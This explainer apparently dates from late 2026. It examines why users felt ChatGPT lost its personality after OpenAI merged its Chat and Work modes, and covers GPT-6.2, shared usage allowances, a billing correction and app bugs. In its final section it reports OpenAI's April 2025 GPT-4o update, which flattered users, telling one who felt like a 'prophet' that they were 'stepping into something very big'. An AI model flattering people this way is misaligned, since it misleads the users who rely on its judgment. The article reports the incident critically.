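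### GPT-6.2 arrived in the same week

OpenAI brought the GPT-6.2 models to Work and Codex first, and to ordinary conversations a week later, according to Softonic's *OpenAI actualiza ChatGPT*. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported the second release just after midnight UTC on 24 November, still the evening of the 23rd in the United States. OpenAI began testing the merged experience on the 24th.

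| When | What OpenAI released | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| About 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in Work and Codex | People who used either tool |
| 23 November, US time | A version of GPT-6.2 Sol for Chat | People who used Chat, as the release reached them |
| 24 November | The merged experience | A small group of Pro subscribers |
| November, more widely in early December | The redesigned mobile app | People who used ChatGPT on a phone |

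Suppose Mags, the baker, was one of the Pro subscribers in the test. On Sunday 22 November she was talking to GPT-6 Sol in the Chat tab. By Wednesday she had a new model and a new mode, so if ChatGPT had stopped teasing her, she couldn't tell which change had caused it. If she had been on Plus, only the model would have changed, but she might still have blamed the merger because she had been reading about it all month.

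A complaint about tone from that week, with no further details, is more likely to concern GPT-6.2 than the merger, because the new model reached far more people. As an invented example, suppose GPT-6.2 reached 10 million people in Chat and one in 1,000 disliked its tone enough to post about it, while the merged experience reached 10,000 people and one in ten posted. The model would account for 10,000 complaints and the merger for 1,000, even though each person who received the merged experience was a hundred times as likely to complain.

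It would be especially useful to hear from people who had the merged experience before GPT-6.2, and there may have been some. PCWPlus' *Az OpenAI egységes ChatGPT-élménnyé akarja összedolgozni a csetelést és a munkát* reported on 3 November that a relatively small number of accounts already had it. That is hard to reconcile with Thibault Sottiaux's announcement three weeks later that OpenAI was starting to introduce it, and the Hungarian site may have mistaken a plan for a release.

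### Instructions written for an agent

The merger could change how ChatGPT talks even if the model stays the same, because OpenAI can give each mode its own system instructions. If the merged experience took its instructions mainly from Work, the model might treat more messages as tasks to complete. When Mags asked whether to drop the lemon tart, it might offer to compare the profit on all her cakes and draft a new price list, and leave out the joke about zesting lemons.

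Work seems to have its own instructions. About three weeks after the launch, Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, tried to reconstruct from the outside how Work operates and found that it runs on the Codex "harness", the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools. Work also has instructions about CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It may attempt one with the user's permission, but must not try to evade a site's safeguards. That instruction doesn't affect tone, but it shows that OpenAI gives an agent directions that wouldn't be needed in ordinary conversation.

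OpenAI's help page also encourages people to write to Work differently, by describing the outcome they want and adding files, constraints and review criteria. Prompts like that will probably get businesslike replies whatever the system instructions contain.

Shlok expected Work's design choices to become the default for a billion people once OpenAI merged it into Chat, and thought the company still had to figure out how to make Work feel as familiar as Chat. But OpenAI could instead have kept Chat's instructions until a user asked for something that required an agent. It is unclear which approach OpenAI took.

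If Work's instructions caused the change, the personality should fade most when a message looks like a work task and less in small talk. Those instructions can't explain the change for anyone who noticed it while still using the separate Chat tab.

### A different model

The simplest explanation is the new model, since training shapes how a model talks. GPT-6.2 also came in more than one version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models for Work and Codex as "a new standard for professional work". According to Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026), the later Chat release was a version of Sol optimised for everyday conversation, so OpenAI evidently thought that conversation needed its own tuning.

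If the Work version answers in the merged experience, testers lost the conversational tuning just as everyone else received it. OpenAI also advertised that the Work models achieve better results with fewer output tokens. That could mean shorter replies, with less room for jokes. But the visible answers may not be much shorter, because output tokens can include reasoning that the user never sees.

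A user can also get a different model without choosing one. Work's "Default" setting puts combinations of models and reasoning levels on one slider. When OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra to Work in October, it warned in its release notes that some Plus and Pro users might see Terra on the slider in place of GPT-6.1 Sol. If the merged experience has the same kind of slider, someone could leave it in the same position and still end up talking to a different model.

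Levytam listed gains for the Chat version in image understanding, web research and following instructions, but not in tone. A model that follows instructions more closely should be better at keeping to "be blunt and tease me a little", but it might also overdo it and put a joke in every reply. If Mags could switch back to GPT-6 Sol with everything else unchanged and still found the replies flat, she could rule out the new model as the cause.

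### Settings that do not reach the model

The merged experience might instead fail to pass on what the user has written or what ChatGPT has remembered, though most of the evidence on memory suggests that it does carry over. Shlok found that ChatGPT keeps a running profile of the user and gives it to Work when a task begins, along with a short summary of recent tasks and files. Work can also use a tool called Personal Context to look up earlier conversations from both modes, and a task inside a project receives the project's instructions.

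Shlok pieced this together by exploring Work with Codex's help, and OpenAI could have changed the details by November. But if Work already had access to all this in July, OpenAI would have had to remove some of that access for the merged experience to lose Ruth's recipe.

It is harder to tell whether custom instructions affect Work, because Shlok does not discuss them. OpenAI tells people who share a scheduled Work task that the recipient does not get their saved memories or custom instructions. This is a small hint that custom instructions play a part in Work, since OpenAI would otherwise have less reason to mention them, but OpenAI may just be reassuring people about their privacy.

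Mags could check by adding an odd request to her custom instructions, such as ending every reply with the word "rhubarb", and then starting a new conversation, since an edit might not affect an old one. If "rhubarb" turns up, her instructions are reaching the model and the problem is probably somewhere else.

The two lines about teasing could still have less influence than they used to, because they are a small part of an agent's input, which may also include descriptions of its tools, the contents of files and notes on recent tasks. The sample summary in Shlok's article contains little more than a task's title, the request and a file name. From a similar summary, the model would learn what Mags had been working on, but not the tone of those conversations.

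### A new default style, and the case of the missing names

OpenAI sometimes changes how ChatGPT talks without changing its modes. A February update gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the update "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). In June the company announced that GPT-5.5 Instant was now "more fun to talk to". Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* that paid users got that update first and free users were due to get it within a day.

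The October release of GPT-6 in Chat also changed the form of replies. According to OpenAI's release notes, a feature called Intelligent UI let ChatGPT answer with diagrams, side-by-side comparisons or calculators, and choose the format automatically. Users who liked ChatGPT's chatty paragraphs might already have felt that a comparison chart had no personality, weeks before OpenAI began testing the merged experience.

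The best documented change in style that autumn was in how often ChatGPT used people's names. In September, some users complained on Reddit that it began nearly every reply with their name. OpenAI told the model to use names less often. After GPT-6.2 came out in late November, a user on X made the opposite complaint, that ChatGPT had not used their name in six different conversations even though it had their name and preferences.

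Others reported the same thing on Reddit around that time. When some asked why, ChatGPT replied that it had instructions to avoid their names unless they explicitly asked it to use them. It remembered one user's preferred nickname but used generic pet names instead.

On 8 December, Keverenge reported in Android Authority that OpenAI's Justin Bleuel had confirmed the problem on X. Bleuel said the company had asked "the previous model" to use names less often and had, "admittedly, overcorrected". A fix to let ChatGPT use names naturally again was on its way to users.

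The evidence for this change is much stronger than the evidence for the lost personality in TechRadar's headline. Anyone can count how often a name appears, the reports began after a known release, and OpenAI accepted that it had caused the change. Still, the evidence consists of user reports and one employee's confirmation, without a controlled test. ChatGPT's own explanation would be weak evidence by itself, since a model can make up a plausible account of its instructions, but Bleuel's statement broadly supports it.

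Bleuel did not explain why people noticed the effect after GPT-6.2 if OpenAI had already given the instruction to the previous model. GPT-6.2 may have obeyed the same instruction more strictly, which would fit its improvement in following instructions. OpenAI may also have strengthened the wording. Either way, the cause lay in the model's instructions, and Bleuel did not attribute the problem to the merger.

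In this case, memory was working but the model didn't use the nickname, so a user could easily have thought ChatGPT had forgotten it. Someone who had written "call me Mags" in their custom instructions might still have been called that, because they had asked explicitly, but someone who relied on memory would have lost a noticeable part of ChatGPT's warmth without changing a setting.

### Faults that switch the model or the mode

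An app can also send a message to the wrong place. *ChatGPT's new mobile UI draws complaints over navigation, customization, and more* (Keverenge, 2026), published on 7 December, describes two possible bugs that users reported after OpenAI redesigned the mobile app. Keverenge connects them to the redesign, not to the merger.

In the first, people on Android and iOS found that ChatGPT kept going back to GPT-6.2 Instant after they had selected another model. One user on OpenAI's forum saw this happen on reopening the app. Instant has its own tuning, so a subscriber who had chosen a slower model could get quicker, less thorough replies in a different voice. This might happen halfway through a conversation, when Mags put down her phone to serve a customer and picked it up again. A subscriber who had used up the shared allowance could notice a similar change if only Instant models were left.

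The second fault left some users stuck in Work, without access to regular or temporary chats. Even a simple greeting would have gone to Work's models, with whatever instructions OpenAI gives those models. Because the separate Chat option was gone, these users could easily have believed that they had been moved to the merged experience. Without temporary chats, they also could not compare a personalised answer with an unpersonalised one, which is one of the few checks an ordinary user can run.

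These faults are a poor explanation for the complaint in TechRadar's headline. OpenAI began releasing the redesign in November, but Keverenge reported the faults in December, the week after a wider release. The faults would better explain later complaints, particularly from people who noticed the change on their phones but not on a computer.

### A test that could separate the causes

Comparing Mags's saved answers with new ones could show that ChatGPT's tone had changed. To find out why, a tester would need to change one thing at a time. They could start with GPT-6.2 Sol in the Chat tab, with custom instructions on and memory off, and send 20 prompts five times each. The prompts should include small talk, requests for advice and tasks. Each answer should come from a new conversation, so that earlier replies can't influence it.

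The tester would then generate all 100 answers again in each of four other arrangements: with GPT-6 Sol instead, with the merged experience instead of Chat, with custom instructions off in Chat, and with custom instructions off in the merged experience. That makes 500 answers. Raters who don't know where an answer came from would see two at a time and choose the one that sounds more like samples from the user's old conversations.

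The possible causes predict different results:

| If the cause is... | ...the raters should find that |
|---|---|
| Instructions from Work | The merged experience sounds less familiar than Chat, even with the same model and settings |
| A different model | GPT-6 Sol sounds more familiar than GPT-6.2 Sol in the same tab |
| Settings that do not reach the model | Turning custom instructions off changes the answers in Chat but not in the merged experience |
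| A new default style | New answers differ from saved ones in every mode, even when the model has the same name |
| A fault in the app | The difference disappears when the tester checks the model and mode before each message |

If raters can't tell two arrangements apart, they should pick each one about half the time. With 100 pairs, chance alone will usually produce a result between 40% and 60%, so 55% would be weak evidence of a difference, while 80% would be hard to explain by chance. The actual range is somewhat wider because five answers to the same question are not fully independent.

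The hardest part would be keeping the model the same. Chat and Work use different versions of GPT-6.2 Sol, so a tester could see the same name in both places and still be comparing two models. The tester would also need two Pro accounts, one with the merged experience and one without. OpenAI could avoid both problems by keeping one model fixed and changing only the system instructions.

Testing whether the default style changed would also require answers from before the change, which many users already have in their chat history. To check for the missing names, they could count how many replies used the name before and after GPT-6.2, without a rater.

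No test of this kind had surfaced by early December. Shlok examined what information reaches Work but did not compare its tone with Chat's.

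## What were the complaints about usage limits?

On 26 November, Punto Informatico reported that OpenAI had begun merging Chat and Work "despite the feedback". It was referring to feedback about usage limits and access to advanced models, and did not mention personality. The one critic it quoted called the merger the worst thing OpenAI could do at that moment, because it would kill the only feature that made ChatGPT worth paying for. The critic didn't name the feature. They probably meant Chat's separate usage allowance, but they could have meant its manner.

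### How the shared allowance works

Keverenge (2026) explained in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that, until the merger, Work and Codex shared one usage budget and ordinary conversations had a separate one that OpenAI counted in messages.

Under the new rules in OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers have one allowance from December for advanced chats, Work's abilities and Codex. OpenAI measures it in tokens, and more advanced models and more complex tasks generally use more of it. Instant chats use none. A short question to a Thinking model, which reasons at length before it answers, should therefore use much less of the allowance than a request to analyse a long report. Under the old system, each counted as one message.

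Subscribers who use up their allowance can wait for it to reset, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits for some features. They can also keep using Instant without limit, an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch, whose article Ammon News reprinted as *OpenAI says heavy ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner*.

The length of the wait is less clear. Punto Informatico described the allowance as monthly, but the existing one for Work and Codex was not. On 2 November, Swiss journalist Reto Vogt's usage page showed one limit that reset every five hours and another that reset every week. If OpenAI keeps both for the shared allowance, nobody should have to wait longer than a week.

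The Pro subscribers in the November test probably already had the new limits. OpenAI had warned that a small group might see the changes before December, and Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* described the test as a trial of the shared allowance.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Owen, who writes software for Mags's bakery, can send 100 messages a week to advanced models in Chat and use a separate 10 million tokens a week in Work and Codex. An average message to an advanced model uses 20,000 tokens, so his Chat budget comes to about 2 million tokens. OpenAI then replaces both budgets with a single weekly allowance of 12 million tokens, the same total as before.

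| Owen's week | With separate budgets | With the shared allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million tokens of coding and 50 messages | He can do all of it | He can do all of it, using 7 million tokens |
| 12 million tokens of coding, then 50 messages | Codex stops at 10 million, but he can send all 50 messages | He finishes the coding and has nothing left for advanced chat |
| 5 million tokens of coding and 200 messages | Chat stops after 100 messages | He can do all of it, using 9 million tokens |

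Owen gains from the change in the third week, because he can now use leftover coding tokens for conversation. In the second week, he gets more coding done but loses his reserve. He could keep one by stopping at 10 million tokens, but he would have to track his usage himself, which the old system did automatically.

The result depends heavily on the size of the new allowance. If OpenAI made it 9 million tokens instead, Owen would be about 50 messages short in a week with 8 million tokens of coding and 100 messages. That week would have fitted within the old budgets, but it needs 10 million tokens under the new allowance.

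### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not published the size of the shared allowance, so subscribers cannot do this calculation themselves. It also has not published a comparison of each plan's limits before and after the change.

Vogt (2026), in *ChatGPT legt Chat und Work zusammen*, compared ChatGPT's usage limits to a phone contract in which the provider won't say how much data is included, shows only a percentage bar and promises that most customers won't run out. Google and Anthropic don't publish totals either, but they do publish ratios. Google gives Pro subscribers four times as much usage as free users, and Anthropic gives its Pro subscribers at least five times as much. People can't tell from a ratio how much work they can get done, but it helps them decide whether to upgrade.

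Outsiders have tried to measure the allowances by using them up and pricing that usage at the rates developers pay. 爱范儿's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, cites tests published in October by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. On a typical agent workload, a $20 ChatGPT subscription bought about $211 worth of GPT-6.1 Sol a month, while a $20 Claude subscription bought about $1,178 worth of Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was much smaller for the two companies' top models. These figures predate GPT-6.2 and the shared allowance, and they don't translate directly into tokens or finished tasks, but they suggest that subscribers had reason to ask how much they were getting.

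### What subscribers objected to

Many subscribers wanted to keep Chat as a reserve, like the Codex user who could still turn to it when only 1% of their Codex allowance was left. According to 爱范儿, developers would plan a program in Chat, have Codex write it, and go back to Chat to look for faults if their Codex allowance ran out. Under the shared allowance, they may have no advanced model left to help them when the code is half finished.

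Others objected to the price. According to TechCrunch, subscribers on social media and OpenAI's forum feared that they would pay the same fee for less access to advanced reasoning models. They may be right, but that depends on the size of the allowance, which only OpenAI knows. The day after the news broke, a TechRadar writer had predicted that many paying customers would be unhappy with the trade-off.

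Vogt worried that, in the longer term, people would give agents more complex tasks as they got used to what agents can do. Those tasks use more tokens, so a fixed-price subscription would gradually turn into one that charges by use. The merged experience could speed this up. Someone who asks for a presentation in the middle of a chat has started an agent task, and Vogt expected them to find out only afterwards whether it had drawn on their allowance.

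This objection seems stronger than the one about price. Subscribers can get used to a smaller allowance if they know how much of it each request uses, but it is hard to plan their usage when the same text box accepts both questions that use none of it and tasks that use a lot.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says on its help page that it expects "most users won't need to wait for their usage to reset more often" than before. Keverenge took this to mean that most people would reach their limits less often, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. OpenAI's spokesperson also told TechCrunch that a small fraction of the heaviest users might reach their limits sooner, and that the company would keep working on efficiency so that subscribers could get more out of their plans.

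OpenAI's forecast and the complaints could both be accurate. Many users may never have come near a limit before the merger, and they probably won't afterwards. The subscriber who reported using ChatGPT for up to eight hours a day is very likely one of the heaviest users, as are many members of a Reddit community about Codex. Heavy users are also expensive to serve. In a June test by SemiAnalysis, a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro account could use about $14,000 worth of tokens at developers' prices.

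The help page uses the word "most," though, so it would still be correct if 40% of subscribers had to wait more often. The spokesperson's "small fraction" is a firmer commitment, but it would be difficult to hold OpenAI to it without a number.

Counting how often people wait for a reset would also miss those who change their habits to avoid running out. If Owen starts sending half his questions to Instant because he is afraid of running out on Friday, he may never reach a limit, and OpenAI's figures would not show that the limits had affected him.

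### The GPT-6.2 billing correction

Some subscribers did start using up their allowances faster in late November, but for a different reason. Within two days of announcing the first merged accounts, Thibault Sottiaux admitted that OpenAI had made a billing mistake when it released GPT-6.2, deducting too little from most users' allowances for Astra and Sol. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that, with the mistake fixed, "the same work will use more of your plan's usage allowance".

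People would reach their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol than in the previous week. If that means the same work uses 40% more of the allowance with Astra and 25% more with Sol, an allowance that had lasted seven hours of steady work with Astra would now last five, and one that had lasted five hours with Sol would now last four. The mistake had therefore reduced the usage counted against people's limits by about 29% for Astra and 20% for Sol.

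But the previous week is a poor baseline, because OpenAI had never meant to offer the discount. Sottiaux said that even at the corrected rate, an allowance went further with the new models than it had with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026) reports that he attributed this to the new models giving better results with fewer output tokens. So a subscriber who had switched from the older models could have been better off than in early November and still have felt that OpenAI had taken something away.

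Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error* that the correction applied to anyone using the two models in Work or Codex, and that OpenAI expected casual chat users to notice little difference. Most people's conversations in the Chat tab did not yet count against that allowance. The correction was separate from the merger, but the timing made the two easy to confuse. A Plus subscriber who ran out of Codex usage early that week, and had just read that Chat and Codex would share a limit, might well have thought the shared limit already applied to them.

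OpenAI did not charge anyone for the earlier shortfall. 凤凰网's *OpenAI承认GPT-6.2计费出错* (2026) reported that Go, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers each got one extra reset, which they could save for later, and that Business users also got Fast Mode free until the end of the year. A full weekly reset would make up for about two and a half weeks of the lost discount for someone who used Astra up to the weekly limit every week, but would be worth nothing to someone who never reached the limit.

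### When the allowance decides which model answers

The limits can also affect ChatGPT's personality, because a subscriber who has used up the allowance can talk only to Instant, which may sound different even with the same custom instructions and memory. Before the merger, this could happen when someone ran out of advanced messages in Chat. Now work that has nothing to do with conversation can also cause it. Suppose Mags usually talks to GPT-6.2 Sol, and on Thursday she has ChatGPT rebuild the bakery's website, which uses the last of her allowance. On Friday she asks about the lemon tart and gets an answer from Instant. The answer might be blander or chattier than she is used to, and she may not realize that the work on the website caused the change.

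People who are trying to save their allowance may also notice a difference. 爱范儿 advises subscribers to use Instant or a lighter model for everyday questions and translation, and to start a new conversation when they change the subject. Starting a new conversation saves tokens because ChatGPT resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message. Suppose each question and answer adds 500 tokens. The first exchange then uses 500 tokens, the fortieth uses 20,000, and all 40 use 410,000. Four conversations of ten exchanges each would use 110,000. The real saving may be smaller, because OpenAI could deduct less from the allowance for text that the model has already processed.

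A long conversation also develops a tone. Someone who has spent weeks in one thread with an advanced model, as a novelist might, would use the most tokens by continuing, but starting again would mean losing the tone that had built up. The Plus subscriber who objected to the merger because they write fiction in ChatGPT could therefore have been worried about both tokens and voice.

At first, it was unclear which models counted as Instant. In the German version of ChatGPT, Vogt found two models, GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, under a setting called "Sofort" ("immediately"). OpenAI didn't explain in its email or in the app whether both were exempt from the allowance. A careful user might have avoided a model they liked because they thought using it would count against their allowance.

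If ChatGPT sounds different because a user has used up their allowance, the familiar voice should return when the allowance resets and they select their usual model again. It should return immediately if they buy credits that cover that model. If the replies still seem unfamiliar after that, the change probably has another cause.

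## How did OpenAI respond, and what could users do?

By 8 December 2026, no public statement had surfaced from OpenAI, including from Sam Altman, about the complaint that people had lost ChatGPT's personality in the merged experience. Thibault Sottiaux had explained the purpose of the test, Justin Bleuel had answered complaints about names and the mobile app, and support staff had replied to at least one critic of the merger. Bleuel came closest to addressing the complaint when he admitted that ChatGPT had become too reluctant to use people's names, but that admission concerned the model's instructions.

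OpenAI responded faster in July, when Sottiaux acknowledged complaints about the confusing new desktop app the day after its release and promised specific repairs, as 9to5Mac reported. In November, the company may have received far fewer complaints about personality than about limits. It may also have had no simple fix, since restoring a missing list of chats is much easier than restoring ChatGPT's sense of humour.

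### The test and the wider release

OpenAI was running the Pro test to gather feedback before a wider release. Jagran expected that release in December, but OpenAI had committed only to introducing the shared allowance that month. In its email at the start of November, OpenAI said the new interface would later reach "more people" but, as Vogt noted, gave no date. In July, Greg Brockman had said only that the company hoped to remove the Work tab by the end of the year. OpenAI could therefore introduce the shared allowance on time and still hold back the interface if the test went badly.

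The wider release does not seem to have begun by early December. On 30 November, Faisal still described the release as limited to a small group of Pro subscribers. A week later, the recent entries in OpenAI's release notes did not mention the merged experience. This omission is only weak evidence, because the notes also left out the wider release of the mobile redesign, which had just taken place.

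If OpenAI introduced the shared allowance in December as planned, it had one to five weeks to learn from the test first. That is long enough to find a fault or reword the model's instructions, but rather short for finding out whether people get used to a new voice. The help page announcing the allowance also gave little sign that feedback could change it.

### The reply to a worried novelist

OpenAI's support staff replied to the Plus subscriber who writes fiction and feared losing the existing chat experience. According to 爱范儿, they said that the desktop app still let people choose between Chat and Work, that Codex kept its own view, and that existing users could keep using ChatGPT Classic at first.

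Support's reply to the novelist probably wasn't a concession, though it sounds like one. It closely resembles OpenAI's help page *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, where the company tells users of the older app that "no migration is required at launch". That launch was the July release of the new desktop app, which offered Chat and Work as separate choices. Support seems to have reassured the novelist by describing the arrangement that the merger was about to replace.

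The reply, as 爱范儿 reported it, also did not mention the shared allowance or the automatic routing of tasks, the two things the novelist had objected to. It gave no date for when the choice between Chat and Work would disappear.

### Changes to the mobile app and to voice

OpenAI engaged more directly with complaints about a separate project, the redesign of its mobile app. It began releasing the redesign on 19 November to adult Pro subscribers and a small group of Plus subscribers, initially excluding the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Korea. A subscriber in London who noticed a change in ChatGPT that week could rule out the new layout as the cause. OpenAI extended the redesign to more people in early December.

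Many complaints were about starting a conversation, after OpenAI moved the "New chat" button from the top right corner into a three-dot menu. On 7 December, Bleuel wrote on X that the company had done this to simplify the app, showed three other ways to start a chat, and asked whether they were beginning to feel natural. Keverenge reported that when someone suggested bringing the button back, Bleuel hinted that OpenAI might, but did not commit to it.

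People who organise their work in projects found that their project chats now also appeared in the general history, with no apparent way to hide them, and that project icons had lost their individual colours. On OpenAI's forum, a support representative offered to pass on one user's requests for coloured icons, a filter to separate ChatGPT chats from Codex chats and an easier way to report bugs, but had no timeline to share for those changes.

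At first, some users could turn off the redesign in Settings and return to the old layout. After the December update, people reported that this option was gone.

OpenAI also announced on 10 November that it would retire ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard voice modes on 11 December in favour of GPT-Live, a newer voice model that it said virtually all voice users had already adopted. Anyone who still preferred an older mode would lose it in the same month as the planned shared allowance, and could easily blame the merger for the loss.

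### Was the test a fair one?

A small test is a reasonable way to introduce a change like the merger. OpenAI gave users about three weeks' notice, started with a limited group and asked for their opinions. Complaints from that group are partly a sign that the test was working, and the company deserves some time to act on them.

But Pro subscribers are an odd group to ask about personality. They pay between $100 and $500 a month, many presumably for demanding work, and they may judge the merged experience mainly by how well it completes tasks. The novelist was on Plus, and someone who uses ChatGPT mostly for company may well be on Plus or Free. OpenAI could hear very little about tone from its testers and still have a problem with tone once other subscribers get access.

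Testers also seem to have had no way to return to the previous version. OpenAI had given some people a switch for the mobile redesign, but no similar switch is known for the merged experience. A tester who disliked it could complain, look for an older app or leave.

A switch would also have been useful to OpenAI. Suppose the company gave the merged experience to 10,000 people, and 2,000 of them went back to the separate tabs within a week. If OpenAI asked them why and 300 chose "It doesn't sound like my ChatGPT", it would know that at least 3% of testers had switched back because of tone. It would also have heard from people who never post on Reddit. Without a switch, it is hard to tell which testers are content and which have given up complaining.

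OpenAI may have left out the switch because maintaining two versions takes work and people who can go back may never give the new one a proper try. Those reasons would justify making the switch temporary, but they are weaker reasons for having none during a test, when OpenAI was still supposed to be deciding what to change.

### Repairing the voice inside ChatGPT

OpenAI has not published advice for people who dislike how the merged experience talks. It usually responds to complaints about tone by offering customisation. When OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) noted that GPT-5.2 offered more customisation for people who missed GPT-4o's warmth. The other options come from OpenAI's general help pages, journalists and users.

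| Step | Where it comes from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite custom instructions and check the preset | OpenAI's general advice on personalisation | The new model may follow them in a different style |
| Review memory | OpenAI's general advice | It can't restore a joke that ChatGPT never saved |
| Choose a model by hand | An option OpenAI provides | It works only while OpenAI still offers the model |
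| Stay on ChatGPT Classic | OpenAI permits it, but recommends the new app | The app closes on 30 January 2027 |
| Use the website as if it were an app | TidBITS | The merger may reach the website too |
| Export data | A tool OpenAI provides | It saves the conversations, not the model |
| Move to another service | Users | The user has to shape a personality again |

Mags should begin with the settings, because they are easy to check. She should first copy her custom instructions into a document outside ChatGPT, then check that the text, the preset and the sliders are as she left them. If they are, she can try replacing a description of the voice with examples of it.

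A new model could follow the instruction "Be blunt and tease me a little" and still be funny in the wrong way. Including the old answer about the lemon tart, in which ChatGPT accused her of trying to get out of zesting lemons, would show the model what she means. That answer is about 170 characters long, so four like it would take up less than half of the 1,500 characters that custom instructions allow. The examples should cover different subjects, or the model may keep bringing up lemons.

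If custom instructions don't seem to reach the model, Mags can paste the same text into her first message. This should work in any mode, but she will have to repeat it in every new conversation. She could also put the text in a project. OpenAI says that a Work chat started from a project uses the project's context, so this may preserve the voice she wants after the merger.

Memory takes longer to repair. Mags can read what ChatGPT has kept about her, correct it and ask it to remember missing details, such as her nickname or who invented the tart. In a June release note, OpenAI also described a way to return to the older system of saved memories. Its list of separate memories should be easier to check than a summary that ChatGPT keeps rewriting, but it may hold less of what came up in passing.

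Choosing an older model is the most direct remedy if GPT-6.2 caused the change. Mags would have to check her choice whenever she opens the mobile app, because the app reportedly switches people back to Instant. Sottiaux says GPT-6.2 uses up an allowance more slowly than its predecessors, so subscribers who stay with an older model could also reach the shared limit sooner.

### Staying on ChatGPT Classic

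On a computer, ChatGPT Classic is the closest option to the experience before the merge, because it has no Work tab. Some Mac users also preferred it because it was built for the Mac, whereas OpenAI built its replacement with Electron, a framework for building desktop apps with web technology. When the new desktop app came out, TidBITS's *OpenAI Shuffles ChatGPT Apps, Kills Atlas Browser, Improves Voice* suggested reinstalling Classic or running the ChatGPT website as an app.

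At the start of November, OpenAI began showing Classic's remaining users a notice that the app would stop working on 30 January 2027. Loupia (2026), in *ChatGPT Classic va disparaître au profit de la nouvelle application d’OpenAI*, reported that the notice appeared on Macs and PCs. In it, OpenAI asked people to move to the new app and promised that all their chats would move with them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将停用旧版ChatGPT Classic应用，合并聊天和工作标签页* (2026). Someone who went back to Classic on 8 December would have had a little over seven weeks before it stopped working.

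In late November, more than three weeks after the notice appeared, OpenAI still told readers of its help page that they could keep using Classic and gave no closing date. A subscriber who found that page first could reasonably have thought that the old app was a lasting alternative.

The same page says that Classic still receives model updates, but AppleInsider's *ChatGPT Classic app getting killed off, in favor of desktop app* (2026) reported that the app "hasn't seen a new model in a while". 凤凰网 described Classic as increasingly unreliable because OpenAI had tied its newer models more closely to features found only in the new app, such as a setting for how much the model reasons. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI was updating the older models in Classic without adding the latest ones.

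Mags might like Classic's lack of new models, though it gives most people a reason to leave. Without GPT-6.2, the app might still answer in the voice she knows. She can't count on that, because the model runs on OpenAI's computers whichever app she uses, and the company can retire it or change its instructions before January. The shared allowance is tied to her subscription, so it would probably apply in Classic too. Classic also won't help when she talks to ChatGPT on her phone behind the counter.

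### Taking the conversations elsewhere

ChatGPT also lets users request a copy of their data. If OpenAI keeps its promise, Mags won't need one to keep her chats when Classic closes, but a copy would protect her against mistakes and give her old replies to use as examples. It would also let her check whether ChatGPT used to be funnier. The export may not contain everything, so it would be safer to save her custom instructions and memories separately.

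She could give the same examples to another company's model. The subscriber who bought a Google AI plan would have to start in roughly the same way. The new service would have only the information that person gave it, and its model would behave differently because it was trained differently. Moving to Claude would not restore a separate chat mode either, because Anthropic had already merged its chat with Cowork in September.

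People who are leaving over limits have a stronger case. 爱范儿 cites estimates by the researcher Adam Holter, current to 23 November, of what each subscription's full usage would cost at developers' prices. By that measure, a $20 Claude plan was worth about 4.3 times as much as ChatGPT Plus. At $200 a month, Claude was worth about 2.2 times as much as ChatGPT Pro, and Google's Gemini about 1.6 times as much. These ratios matter much less to someone who mostly wants a familiar voice and rarely reaches a limit.

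Before cancelling, Mags could try another service's free version for a week, with her own instructions and a few old replies, to see whether it sounds more like the ChatGPT she misses than the new one does. If it doesn't, she will still have her ChatGPT subscription.

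## What happened in earlier disputes over ChatGPT's personality?

OpenAI had given way to complaints about ChatGPT's personality before. In 2025 it withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering, brought back a model it had just removed, and kept a voice mode it had planned to retire. In 2026 it retired older models as planned and adjusted the newer ones instead. People who complained in November 2026 therefore had some reason to hope for a reversal, but their best examples were more than a year old.

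| When | What changed | Who objected | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | An update made GPT-4o flatter people | Users on social media | Began withdrawing it three days after completing the release |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o | People attached to GPT-4o, and people who worked with it | Restored it for paying users within days |
| September 2025 | Standard voice was due to end | Voice users | Dropped the plan a day after the deadline |
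| February 2026 | GPT-4o left ChatGPT for good | Its remaining users | Kept to its date |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT | Writers, developers and people who used it for emotional support | Kept to its date |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant got a new tone | At least one forum user, who left | Changed the tone again in June |
| November 2026 | OpenAI announced the end of two older voice modes | A small, vocal group | No reversal had surfaced by 8 December |

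### The flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. That weekend, people posted examples of how agreeable it had become. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes one in which a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and GPT-4o replied that they were "stepping into something very big".

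On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

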